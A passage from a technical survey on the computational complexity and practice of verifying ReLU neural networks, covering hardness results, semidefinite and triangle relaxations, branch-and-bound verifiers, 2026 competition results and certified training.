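3. Repeat this for every hidden layer. A network with l layers, counting the output layer, has l − 1 hidden layers and therefore at most on the order of n^((l−1)d) regions.
4. Solve a linear program on each region and take the smallest result, which is p*.

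In the three-input example, the six ReLUs switch along only three planes, which cut the box into six regions, one for each ordering of the inputs. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons has at most 5,051 regions. But the collision-avoidance networks from the first section have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, which raises the bound to 50^30, or about 10^51.

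For fixed d and l the running time is polynomial, but the exponent grows with d. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time g(d) × N^c, where N is the input length, g is any function, and c doesn't depend on d. For N = 1,000 and d = 10, a running time of 2^d × N², which has this form, is about 10^9, whereas N^d is 10^30.

Two standard tools, W[1]-hardness and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, show that such algorithms are unlikely. A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class W[1], which includes finding k mutually connected nodes in a graph, with k as the parameter. If 3-SAT has no subexponential-time algorithm, which is the Exponential Time Hypothesis from the previous section, then no W[1]-hard problem has a fixed-parameter algorithm.

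Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network's output is positive anywhere is W[1]-hard in d, even with one hidden layer. The same holds for approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, for any fixed number of layers, the exponent of n in the running time must grow at least in proportion to d. In this sense listing the regions is essentially optimal, though the theorem does not rule out a smaller constant, such as an exponent of d/2.

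These results rest on the clique reduction from the section on approximating the minimum, which needs only one input per colour, so finding a clique of k nodes becomes a question about a network with k inputs. A reduction from 3-SAT with one input per variable would not show hardness for networks with few inputs. Clipping the output to [0,1] adds no inputs. If the hypothesis is true, then for networks with two hidden layers and outputs in [0,1], achieving even an error just below 1/2 requires a running time whose exponent is proportional to d.

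Some questions become easier when the input dimension d is small. Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output takes time (d + 1)^d times a polynomial, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d. Froese and colleagues show that this advantage disappears with more hidden layers.

### One input and four neurons per layer

With a single input, the bound on the number of regions is on the order of n^(l−1), so hard networks have to be deep. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, an October 2026 preprint, shows that they can be narrow, using a reduction from 3-SAT with one input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer.

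The reduction stores a whole assignment in one number. In base 4, the first digit is 1 if the first variable is true and 3 if it is false, and each later digit encodes the next variable in the same way. For example, "true, false" becomes 0.13 in base 4, which is 7/16. Numbers that start with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and numbers that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. Because there is a gap between these intervals, a continuous piecewise linear function can return the correct digit on both. Multiplying the number by 4 and subtracting this digit moves the next digit to the front. The network reads all the digits once per clause, records whether the clause is true, and finally counts the false clauses.

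Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid codes, and one of them might produce a count of 0 by accident. The network therefore first tests x by applying the following function once per variable:

F(x) = 4x − 1 if 1/4 ≤ x < 1/2,  4x − 3 if 3/4 ≤ x ≤ 1,  and 1 otherwise.

For v variables, the result after v rounds is 0 at exactly the 2^v valid codes. With two variables, these are 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16. Since F jumps at 1/4 and 3/4, a ReLU network has to replace the jumps with very steep slopes. The slopes create extra zeros, but these all lie very close to codes with too few digits, and a later step fills in the missing digits with 1s. The fourth neuron in each layer carries the test result to the end, where the network adds it to the number of false clauses.

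If the formula is satisfiable, the minimum output over [0,1] is 0. If it is not, the output is at least 1/2 everywhere. Writing N(x) for the output, we can add one more layer and compute

1 − ReLU(1 − 2N(x)).

This lies between 0 and 1, and its minimum is 0 if the formula is satisfiable and 1 otherwise. The threshold of 1/2 from the general theorem therefore applies even to networks with one input and four neurons per layer. The preprint also proves that without clipping, for m clauses and any η > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish a minimum of 0 from one of at least (1/8 − η)m on networks whose outputs are at most 2m.

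With one neuron per layer, the problem is easy because the network computes a monotone function, which has its minimum at an end of the interval. The cases of two and three neurons per layer are open.

The construction relies on exact arithmetic. The steep slopes cover an interval of width 4^−(m² + m + 2mv + 2v + 2), which is about 10^−77 for eight clauses and three variables. In double precision, 1/4 minus this width rounds to 1/4, so standard software would not compute the intended network. A double-precision number also has only 53 significant bits, enough to store 26 variables. The theorem rules out an efficient exact method that works for every narrow network, but it gives little reason to expect difficulty at the precision practical networks use.

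*Iterated Narrow Networks*, a companion preprint, considers a block of width 4 applied repeatedly to its own output, as in a control loop. Such blocks can simulate any Turing machine. Deciding whether some starting point in a box reaches a target region within T steps is NP-complete if the running time may grow with the value of T. It is complete for the much larger class NEXP if T is written in binary, because a short description can then specify exponentially many steps. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable.

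The preprint also states that approximating the worst-case output within any error below 1/4 is equally hard in all three cases. It bases this claim on an extra coordinate that becomes positive when the simulation reads an invalid digit, but that positive value can be arbitrarily small. For example, if four times the encoded number is 2.001, just outside the valid range, the coordinate is 0.001. Proving a fixed gap therefore requires a further argument, which *Fractal Gadgets* supplies for ordinary networks by making the slopes steep enough.

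### Noise in the weights

Some hard instances depend on exact coincidences that a little noise would destroy. The simplex method for linear programming takes exponential time on certain contrived problems, but Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed in 2004 that a version of it runs in polynomial expected time after small random noise is added to the numbers in any problem. In this approach, called smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses the instance and the running time is averaged over the noise.

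Soltanalian proves that noise does not help exact verification in the same way. In his model, every weight and bias present in the network receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then is clipped to [−2, 2] and rounded to a fixed number of binary digits. The theorem sets σ to 2^−11, about 0.0005. If a sound and complete verifier had polynomial expected running time for every choice of the original network, NP would be contained in BPP. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer, inputs in a unit box, at most three inputs per hidden neuron, and original weights between −1 and 1.

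The proof uses the network with four ReLUs per clause, whose maximum is a third of the largest number of clauses that an assignment can satisfy:

1. By Håstad's theorem, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least m/10 clauses false. The network's maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second. The midpoint, 19m/60, is m/60 away from both.
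2. Changing one weight or bias by t moves the output by at most 2t at any input, and by less for the weights and bias of the output layer. Adding up these limits for all the numbers belonging to one clause gives about 22.
3. The average size of the noise on one number is about 0.8σ, or 0.0004. The average total shift is therefore at most about 0.009m, roughly half the available margin of m/60, or 0.017m.
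4. The noise terms are independent, so random fluctuations in their total grow only like √m. The probability that the noise changes the verdict is at most e^(−m/8).

The margin stays larger than the expected shift because both grow with the number of clauses. If an unsatisfiable formula were guaranteed to have only one false clause, the margin would stay at 1/6, and the bound on the expected shift would exceed it once the formula had about 20 clauses.

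The theorem concerns exact verification when an adversary chooses the original network and noise does not create new connections. The margin left in the calculation is large enough to allow an error of 1% of the output range, so approximation this fine is hard too. The argument does not extend to errors near 1/2, because it doesn't cover the clipping layer that magnified the gap in the noise-free proof.

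### Sums of differences and the maximum cut

Guarantees become possible when the network has a special form. Soltanalian notes that, for a graph with one input per node, the network

C(x) = the sum of |xi − xj| over all edges

has the graph's maximum cut as its maximum over the unit box, by the same corner argument as in the three-input example.

The triangle relaxation allows every edge to contribute 1, so its upper bound is the number of edges, E. Every graph has a cut with at least half its edges, since a random division of the nodes cuts each edge with probability 1/2. The bound is therefore at most twice the maximum cut, and it can be nearly that large. On the complete graph with 100 nodes, E is 4,950 and the maximum cut is 2,500.

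Goemans and Williamson (1995), in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming*, use the semidefinite relaxation to do much better:

1. Solve the relaxation, which assigns a unit vector to each node and counts (1 − cos θ)/2 for an edge whose two vectors meet at an angle θ. Call the total S.
2. Choose a random hyperplane through the origin and divide the nodes according to the side on which their vectors lie.
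3. The hyperplane separates two vectors at an angle θ with probability θ/π. This is never less than 0.878 times (1 − cos θ)/2, and the ratio is lowest at about 134 degrees.

The cut therefore has at least 0.878S edges on average, and the maximum cut lies between 0.878S and S. For a cycle of five nodes, the maximum cut is 4, S is about 4.52, and the triangle bound is 5. For the complete graph with 100 nodes, S equals the maximum cut of 2,500.

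The verification problem here is to bound the minimum of 1 − C(x)/E, which lies between 0 and 1/2. The triangle relaxation returns the trivial lower bound of 0 for every graph. The semidefinite lower bound is at most 0.122 below the minimum, because S is at most E. The random cut is an input to the network, so it gives an upper bound on the minimum, and the two bounds differ by at most 0.122 on average. For general networks, no efficient method can guarantee a difference below 1.

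The guarantee bounds the cut to within a factor, but it does not do the same for the minimum. In the three-input example, the cut is 2 and S is 2.25, but subtracting them from 2.5 gives 0.5 and 0.25, which are a factor of 2 apart. The guarantee also depends on the cut formulation. The direct ReLU formulation from the earlier section counts sin(θ/2) for an edge, and the same rounding argument then gives a factor of only 2/π, or about 0.637, which is still better than the triangle relaxation's 1/2.

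Håstad proved that guaranteeing a factor above 16/17, about 0.941, is NP-hard. Under a further assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture, Khot and others showed that 0.878 is the best factor an efficient algorithm can guarantee.

### Input-convex networks

The network C is an input-convex network, a class that Amos, Xu and Kolter introduced in *Input Convex Neural Networks* (2017). The weights in the first layer can have any sign, but all weights out of a hidden layer must be non-negative. Later layers may also receive the inputs directly, with weights of any sign. The output is a convex function of the input because a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is the ReLU of a convex function.

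Minimising such a network over a box or any other convex set is a convex problem. For a box, the triangle relaxation is also exact. The relaxation requires each ReLU's output y to be at least 0 and at least its input z. Starting with the first layer, we can lower every y to max(0, z) without raising anything in later layers, since all the weights on y are non-negative. This gives the values the network actually computes on that input, with an output no larger than the relaxed one, so the relaxed minimum equals p*.

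Maximising a convex function over an l1 ball is still easy, because the maximum is attained at a corner and the ball has only 2d corners for d inputs. A box has 2^d corners, and finding the best one for the network C is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

Adding one more ReLU to C removes the 0.878 guarantee. To see why, take a version of 3-SAT in which a clause is true when its three literals are not all equal, which is also NP-hard. Create two nodes for each variable, one for the variable and one for its negation, and connect them with an edge. For each clause, add a triangle of edges between its three literals. A cut separates at most two edges of each triangle, so with v variables and m clauses it has at most K = v + 2m edges. It reaches K only if every variable is on the opposite side from its negation and every clause has literals on both sides. Such a cut exists exactly when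 the formula is satisfiable. Now let

f(x) = ReLU(C(x) − K + 1).

This is an input-convex network with outputs between 0 and 1 on the unit box. Its maximum is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 otherwise. So approximating the maximum of an input-convex network to within any error below 1/2 is NP-hard, even though its minimum is easy to find. The extra ReLU stretches a difference of one edge to the full output range, as the clipping layer did in the general proof.

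A two-class classifier with a convex score is therefore easy to verify for the class with positive scores and hard for the class with negative ones. With more classes, the margin is a difference of two scores, which need not be convex even if both scores are. Every function that a ReLU network computes is the difference of two convex piecewise linear functions, so requiring convex scores does not really restrict the margin.

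Froese and colleagues also show that convexity makes the Lipschitz constant easier to compute. Computing it takes polynomial time for l1 distances and is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, d, for l∞ distances. One way to see this is to remove all biases from the network and call the result f0. Moving far enough in a direction s makes the biases negligible, and the slope of a convex function never decreases along the way, so the largest slope in that direction is f0(s). For l1 distances we need the largest partial derivative in absolute value, so it is enough to evaluate f0 with each input in turn set to 1 and −1 and the others at 0. For l∞ distances we evaluate f0 at all 2^d vectors whose entries are 1 or −1. For the sum of differences in the three-input example, the l∞ calculation gives 4, the Lipschitz constant found in the previous section.

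### The longest vector in a zonotope

The case of Euclidean distances falls between these two extremes. A network with one hidden layer that adds up ReLU(ai · x) for vectors a1, …, an has a gradient equal to the sum of the ai whose neurons are active. These sums are corners of a zonotope, the set of all sums Σ ti ai with each ti between 0 and 1. The longest vector in the zonotope ends at a corner, so its length is the network's Lipschitz constant.

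Finding this length exactly is NP-hard. Froese and colleagues cite several independent 2026 papers, including one by Cao and colleagues, that prove that it is W[1]-hard in the dimension d. The results cover every lp norm with p strictly between 1 and infinity. But approximating the length is fixed-parameter tractable. Cao and colleagues give a deterministic algorithm, and Froese and colleagues give a randomised one.

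A simple version of the idea uses a fixed list of directions. For any direction r, the largest value of r · z over the zonotope is the sum of the positive parts of r · ai, which takes one pass over the vectors ai to compute. If the list contains a direction close to that of the longest vector in the zonotope, the best value found is close to the true length. In the plane, 36 directions spaced 10 degrees apart keep the error to at most 0.4%. In d dimensions, about 21^d directions guarantee an error of at most 10% in any lp norm with p at least 1. That number of directions is practical for a few inputs but not for images.

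When the dimension d is large, semidefinite relaxation gives a weaker guarantee that doesn't depend on d. The squared length is a convex quadratic function of the ti. Yurii Nesterov proved in 1998 that random rounding achieves at least 2/π of the relaxed value for such functions. Taking square roots shows that the relaxation overestimates the Euclidean Lipschitz constant by a factor of at most √(π/2), or about 1.25. This bound holds only when the output weights are non-negative, as in an input-convex network. The previous section ruled out any constant-factor guarantee for general networks with two hidden layers.

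### Quadratic classifiers

A quadratic classifier labels an input by the sign of a quadratic function of that input. It shows how the norm affects what we can guarantee, although it is not a ReLU network.

Suppose the score near an input a is f(a + z) = c − zᵀAz, where c is positive and the symmetric matrix A has a zero diagonal. The largest value of zᵀAz over an l2 ball of radius r is λr², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of A. The l2 distance to the decision boundary is therefore √(c/λ), which we can compute efficiently.

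In the l∞ norm, maximising zᵀAz over a box includes the maximum-cut problem, so the exact distance is NP-hard to compute. We can still certify a radius and limit how far it is from the truth:

1. Let S be the semidefinite upper bound on zᵀAz when every entry of z lies between −1 and 1. On a box of radius r, the bound is r²S, so the radius √(c/S) is safe.
2. A rounding method by Charikar and Wirth (2004) finds a corner of the box where zᵀAz is at least S/(k ln n), for n inputs and some constant k.
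3. Moving from a towards this corner by √(k ln n) times the safe radius makes the score 0 or negative.

The true distance is therefore at most √(k ln n) times the certified one. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, prove a guarantee of this order for general quadratic classifiers, which can also have linear terms. For 784 inputs, √(ln n) is about 2.6, not including the constant factor. For general ReLU networks, the results in the previous section rule out guarantees with even exponentially large factors.

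### When the semidefinite relaxation is exact

If the matrix that solves the semidefinite relaxation has rank one, it corresponds to an actual input and the bound is exact. A verifier can check the rank after solving the relaxation, but a few conditions guarantee in advance that the bound is exact.

One condition is that there is only one quadratic constraint. The relaxation then gives the exact minimum of any quadratic function over a Euclidean ball, even if the function is not convex. This result follows from the S-lemma in optimisation theory and extends the eigenvalue calculation above to functions with linear terms. A box needs a separate constraint for each input, so the guarantee no longer holds.

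For the maximum-cut network, the semidefinite and triangle bounds are both exact if the graph is bipartite, meaning that we can divide its nodes into two groups so that every edge runs between the groups. The bounds are exact because the maximum cut of such a graph contains all the edges.

*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Richard Zhang, 2020) considers an attacker who tries to bring the output of a layer in a ReLU network as close as possible to a chosen target vector. With one hidden layer, the semidefinite relaxation of this problem is exact under mild assumptions, but with several it is usually loose. This exactness does not carry over to an arbitrary weighted sum of neuron outputs. In the three-input example, which has only one hidden layer, the direct relaxation returns about −0.10 instead of 0.5.

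### Guarantees and hardness by class

The table lists what polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee, except where it states another running time. Networks in rows that mention an error of 1/2 have outputs between 0 and 1.

| Class | Objective | Best guarantee | Known hardness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d inputs, l layers, width n | minimum | exact in about n^((l−1)d) time | exponent must grow in proportion to d for fixed l, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis |
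| One input, width 1 | minimum | exact | none |
| One input, width 4, any depth | minimum | error 1/2, the trivial answer | NP-hard for any error below 1/2 |
| Noise of 2^−11 on all weights and biases | exact verification | no polynomial expected time for every base network, unless NP is in BPP | holds with one hidden layer |
| Sum of differences over a graph's edges | maximum over a box | factor 0.878 | NP-hard above 16/17 |
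| Input-convex network | minimum over a box | exact | none |
| Input-convex network | maximum over a box | error 1/2, the trivial answer | NP-hard for any error below 1/2 |
| One hidden layer, no biases, non-negative output weights | Lipschitz constant, l2 | factor 1.25, or any fixed accuracy if d is fixed | exact value NP-hard, and W[1]-hard in d |
| Quadratic classifier | adversarial distance, l2 | exact | none |
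| Quadratic classifier | adversarial distance, l∞ | factor of order √(ln n) for n inputs | exact value NP-hard |

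## How tight the bounds are in practice

No efficient method can guarantee a useful bound on the true minimum of every ReLU network, but the winner of the 2026 verification competition settled 94% of the main-track instances. The leading verifiers combine relaxations with branch and bound. A single relaxation of the whole input set would not have been enough to settle that many instances.

### Branch and bound

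For a ReLU network, branch and bound works as follows:

1. Relax the problem and compute a lower bound. If the bound is at least 0, the property holds on this part, and the part is finished.
2. Otherwise, search the part for an input with f(x) < 0. If the search finds one, the property is false and the procedure stops.
3. If neither step settles the part, choose an unstable neuron and split the part in two. The neuron's input is at least 0 in one branch and at most 0 in the other, so its ReLU is linear in both and needs no triangle.
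4. Repeat from step 1 on each branch. The property is true once every branch is finished.

At any time, the smallest bound over all the branches is a valid lower bound on p*. A branch with no unstable neurons is an ordinary linear program, whose minimum is exact, so the procedure eventually ends.

On the three-input example, the triangle relaxation starts with a bound of −0.5 because it lets each of the three pairs contribute 1. Suppose we first split on the sign of x1 − x2. In the branch x1 ≥ x2, this pair contributes exactly x1 − x2, which can still be 1, so the bound stays at −0.5. Splitting this branch on the sign of x2 − x3 gives two cases:

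- If x2 ≥ x3, the two known differences add up to x1 − x3, which is at most 1. The third pair contributes at most 1, so the bound is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.
- If x3 ≥ x2, both known differences can be 1, at the point (1, 0, 1). The relaxation lets the third pair contribute 1 there as well, so the bound is still −0.5. One more split, on x1 − x3, gives two branches with a bound of 0.5 each.

The branch x2 ≥ x1 works the same way. The finished tree has six leaves, one for each ordering of the inputs, and the bound on each leaf is 0.5, the true minimum. The verifier solved 11 relaxed problems. The five at the internal nodes all returned −0.5, so the overall bound did not improve until the last split.

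A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting each input's range at 1/2 gives eight boxes. In the box with x1 ≥ 1/2 and the other two inputs at most 1/2, the signs of x1 − x2 and x1 − x3 are known, and x2 − x3 lies between −1/2 and 1/2. The pairs contribute at most 1 + 1 + 1/2, so the bound is 0. Five other boxes give the same bound, and the remaining two give 1. The overall bound is therefore 0, which proves the property but is still 0.5 below the true minimum. Ladner and colleagues say that PyRAT, which came third in 2026, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

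Linear bound propagation needs an extra step to benefit from a split on a neuron. For example, a network that computes |x| for x between −1 and 1 reduces to x in the branch x ≥ 0, but minimising x over the original box still gives −1. Subtracting βx for some β ≥ 0 cannot raise the function in this branch, so the minimum of (1 − β)x over the box is also a valid lower bound for the branch. At β = 1 this bound is 0, which is exact. The verifier α,β-CROWN is named after these multipliers β and the slopes α of the lower lines, and it optimises both by gradient methods.

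### Keeping the tree small

A network with k unstable neurons can have up to 2^k combinations of active and inactive neurons. For the 300 neurons of a collision-avoidance network, that is about 10^90. A verifier finishes most branches long before fixing every neuron, but the hardness results imply that, unless NP = coNP, no rule for choosing splits keeps the search tree small on every network.

The number of subproblems a verifier must solve depends heavily on which neurons it splits. Suppose the three-input network also had ten unstable neurons with no effect on the output. A verifier that split on these first would create 1,024 copies of the original problem and need 6,144 leaves instead of six. Verifiers therefore estimate how much each split would raise the bound and choose the neuron with the highest estimate.

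Cutting planes reduce the number of splits by tightening the relaxation. A cutting plane is an inequality that excludes some relaxed solutions but no possible counterexample, such as the limit of 2 on the sum of the six ReLU outputs in the three-input example. A verifier has to find such inequalities automatically, and it can derive some from finished branches. Suppose it has proven the property for all inputs where neuron a is active and neuron b is inactive. No counterexample can have this combination, so the verifier can exclude it in every other branch. If pa and pb are 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, the inequality pa ≤ pb does this. α,β-CROWN infers cuts from its search tree in this way, and NeuralSAT similarly derives logical clauses, as SAT solvers do.

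*Clip-and-Verify* (2025), which is part of α,β-CROWN, makes further use of the linear bounds that the verifier has already computed. If f(x) is at least some linear function, then f can be negative only where the linear function is negative. The verifier can shrink the box to that region and recompute the ranges of the neurons. In the branch x1 ≥ x2 of the three-input example, this is enough to avoid any further splits:

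1. The triangle relaxation gives f(x) ≥ 0.5 − (x1 − x2). This is negative only if x1 − x2 exceeds 1/2, so we can restrict x1 to at least 1/2 and x2 to at most 1/2.
2. On the smaller box, x1 − x3 and x3 − x2 both range from −1/2 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1. The triangles shrink, and the new bound is f(x) ≥ 7/6 − (4/3)(x1 − x2). Its minimum is about −0.17.
3. This bound is negative only if x1 − x2 exceeds 7/8. Shrinking the box again, to x1 ≥ 7/8 and x2 ≤ 1/8, raises the minimum to about 0.28, which finishes the branch.

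The other branch is symmetric, so two leaves replace six.

Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists the effect of clipping on two sets of competition problems. Its pages are *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, which covers the stability of neural network controllers, and *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP*, which covers networks for databases and video streaming.

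| Version of α,β-CROWN | Controllers: subproblems | Controllers: time | Databases and streaming: subproblems | Databases and streaming: time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without clipping | 142.3 million | 115 s | 4.4 million | 1,581 s |
| Relaxed clipping | 92.4 million | 99 s | 2.7 million | 1,194 s |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 million | 84 s | 2.1 million | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removes 96% of the subproblems for the controllers but saves only 27% of the time. On the other set it halves the number of subproblems, but each takes nearly four times as long, so the verifier is slower overall. All versions proved the same number of properties, 40 in one set and 194 in the other. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, however, the developers report that clipping can cut both problem size and running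 time by more than half on stability problems of this kind.

### What the leading verifiers solve

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. Its regular track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances, each consisting of one network, one property and a time limit. The limits averaged about 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers and 20 minutes for the largest image classifier. Most of the leading tools ran on a rented machine with one graphics processor. The table is based on Ladner and colleagues' totals.

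| Tool | Proven | Refuted | Unsolved or wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN (1st) | 1,982 (58.8%) | 1,182 (35.0%) | 209 (6.2%) |
| Vibecheck (2nd) | 1,947 (57.7%) | 1,161 (34.4%) | 265 (7.9%) |
| PyRAT (3rd) | 1,586 (47.0%) | 1,093 (32.4%) | 694 (20.6%) |
| NeuralSAT (4th) | 1,639 (48.6%) | 998 (29.6%) | 736 (21.8%) |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 544 (16.1%) | 1,007 (29.9%) | 1,822 (54.0%) |

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, runs a gradient attack and then tries linear bound propagation without branching. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so the sophisticated methods help mainly when the property is true. Branching does not account for the whole difference, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and solved nothing on several benchmarks.

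Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. The tool, which was new in 2026, combines existing techniques such as linear programming, slope optimisation and branch and bound on a graphics processor. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The benchmarks have changed since then, so comparing overall scores would not measure progress.

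Progress is easier to see on the collision-avoidance networks. When researchers first verified them in 2017, some properties took days to check, and the checks on others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Overall, α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Of the 209 instances it did not solve, 190 came from five sets of image classifiers. These classifiers have thousands of inputs, or nearly that many, and most also have many unstable neurons.

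One of the fully solved benchmarks encodes random 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks, much as the hardness proofs do. The formulas have up to 100 variables, and four tools settled all 100 instances. The hardness theorems concern worst-case formulas, so this result doesn't contradict them. Random formulas of this size are easy for SAT solvers too.

Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, replaces a network with an equivalent one that is harder to verify. It does this by making stable neurons unstable. For example, if a neuron's output z always lies between 0.1 and 1, one can replace it with

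0.5 + ReLU(z − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − z).

This always equals z, but both ReLUs are unstable, so relaxing them introduces slack that was not there before. The benchmark has 120 instances, including the original networks. The two leading tools solved all of them, PyRAT solved 94, and SuperSimple solved 52.

### Who chooses the instances

The solved share of 94% applies to the benchmark problems and is not an estimate for any network a user might want to verify. Those who propose a benchmark choose its networks, input sets and time limits, and they generally choose problems they expect some tool to solve. The teams then vote, and a benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of them want it there. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks.

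Using small input sets is one way to keep a benchmark solvable for verifiers. In a benchmark on indoor robots, the camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre. In a power-grid benchmark, the designers adjusted the size of the changes and the allowed violation according to whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample.

Other choices make a benchmark harder. For two sets of image classifiers, with 100 and 200 classes, the proposers removed every image that plain linear propagation could certify, so SuperSimple proved none of the 400 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 266. On a malware classifier without this kind of filtering, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121. Depending on the filter, branching can therefore appear to account for almost none of the proofs or all of them.

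A verifier's score can depend heavily on how the benchmark's instances were selected. Among the benchmarks with ordinary convolutional networks, α,β-CROWN did worst on one whose proposer had selected instances by how long α,β-CROWN took on them. He first ran it on 10,000 images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and it left 5% of the 60,000 instances undecided. He then drew 60 instances in fixed proportions: 12 that took under 10 seconds, 12 that took 10 to 100 seconds, 18 that took longer, and 18 that timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60.

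### Training networks that are easy to verify

Those six networks came from certified training, which adapts the network to the verifier. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a measure of how badly the network does on the training images. Certified training computes the loss from the worst scores that a relaxation allows in a box around each image. With interval bounds, each training step propagates the box through the network, computes a lower bound on the correct label's margin over each wrong label, and applies the usual loss to these bounds. The bounds are functions of the weights, so gradient descent can raise them.

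Certified training removes slack in the bounds that has no effect on the ordinary loss. For example, 10 ReLU(x) − 10 ReLU(x) is always 0, but for x between −1 and 1 it reduces the lower bound from interval arithmetic by 10. Certified training pushes such weights towards 0. In the 2019 experiment by Salman and colleagues, the gap between relaxed and exact bounds nearly closed on networks trained this way.

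Certified training tends to produce networks on which relaxations work well, but it does not change the complexity of verification. Hard networks still exist, and the method does not help with a network that someone else has already trained. Certified training also reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for four of the six networks, all trained on CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks classify more than 95% of test images correctly. The radius is the largest allowed change to each colour value.

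| Radius and network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255, seven layers | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255, seven layers, wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255, seven layers | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255, seven layers, wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose label the verifier has proved no allowed change can alter. The true share of robust images can be higher by up to the number in the last column. At radius 2/255, it lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. The wider network may therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. At 8/255, the verifier leaves few images undecided, so most of the uncertified images are ones that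 the network misclassifies or can be fooled on.

Jovanović and colleagues found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022) that training with a tighter relaxation often gives worse networks, and that loose interval bounds can beat much tighter methods. They explain that tighter bounds can jump or change erratically as the weights change, which can send gradient descent in the wrong direction.

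A small example shows such a jump. For ReLU(x) with x between l and u, CROWN commonly uses the lower line y = 0 if u is smaller than −l and y = x if it is larger. Take ReLU(x) − x/4 for x between −1 and u, which has a true minimum of 0. As u passes 1, CROWN's lower bound drops from about −0.25 to −0.75, while the interval bound, −u/4, changes smoothly. A training step that moves u slightly past 1 would therefore make the loss much worse, and the gradient before the step would not reflect the jump.

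Later work supports this explanation. Balauca and colleagues average the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out the jumps, and report that tight relaxations then train better networks than interval bounds in many settings. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2024) explain that interval training lowers accuracy because interval bounds are tight only if the weights satisfy strong conditions, which limit what the network can learn. The networks in the table were trained on a mix of the interval loss and the loss on attacked images. This makes them more accurate than interval training alone would, but harder to verify, so verifying them relies more on branch and bound.

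### From image classifiers to language models

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. But parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most neurons stable, and other networks with tens of millions of parameters had only two or five inputs.

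The competition's main robustness benchmark for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, uses networks about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16. Transformers' attention layers multiply neuron outputs together and pass the results through exponentials, so a verifier needs linear bounds for products and exponentials as well as for ReLUs. The benchmark contains two image classifiers with two or three layers, three attention heads and at most 76,000 parameters. Its proposers also replaced the usual normalisation layers with a simpler kind. Both networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For each instance, the verifier must prove that changing each colour value by up to 1/255 cannot alter the label. α,β-CROWN proved this for 123 of 200 instances and Vibecheck for 111.

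The tool ACT reported all 200 as proven, although it came tenth overall. Ladner and colleagues do not explain this result. The proposers had filtered out images on which a strong attack succeeded, so if some of ACT's proofs were wrong, the competition would probably not have produced a counterexample.

The competition's language benchmark tests a much smaller component. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. One task is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Each property covers a box that contains the lists for several rewordings of a sentence. The verifier checks only the small classifier, and a counterexample in the box may not correspond to any actual sentence. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these properties and refuted 662.

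By comparison, DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, about 4,900 times as many as VGG16 and nearly nine million times as many as the larger of the two small transformers. The specifications differ even more than the sizes. For an image classifier, the input set is a box of pixel values and f is the difference between two scores. A language model takes sequences of words and produces text, and there is no agreed function that is negative exactly when that text is false or harmful.

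## What a relaxed verdict does and does not establish

If the relaxation gives a lower bound L ≥ 0 on f over the input set, the property holds for the whole set. A bound L < 0 does not by itself determine whether the property holds. An input x in the set with f(x) < 0 refutes the property, no matter how the user found it.

Hardness of approximation does not weaken a non-negative bound. If a relaxation returns a lower bound of 0.25 on a particular network, anyone can check the derivation of p* ≥ 0.25, and the method's performance on other networks does not affect that result.

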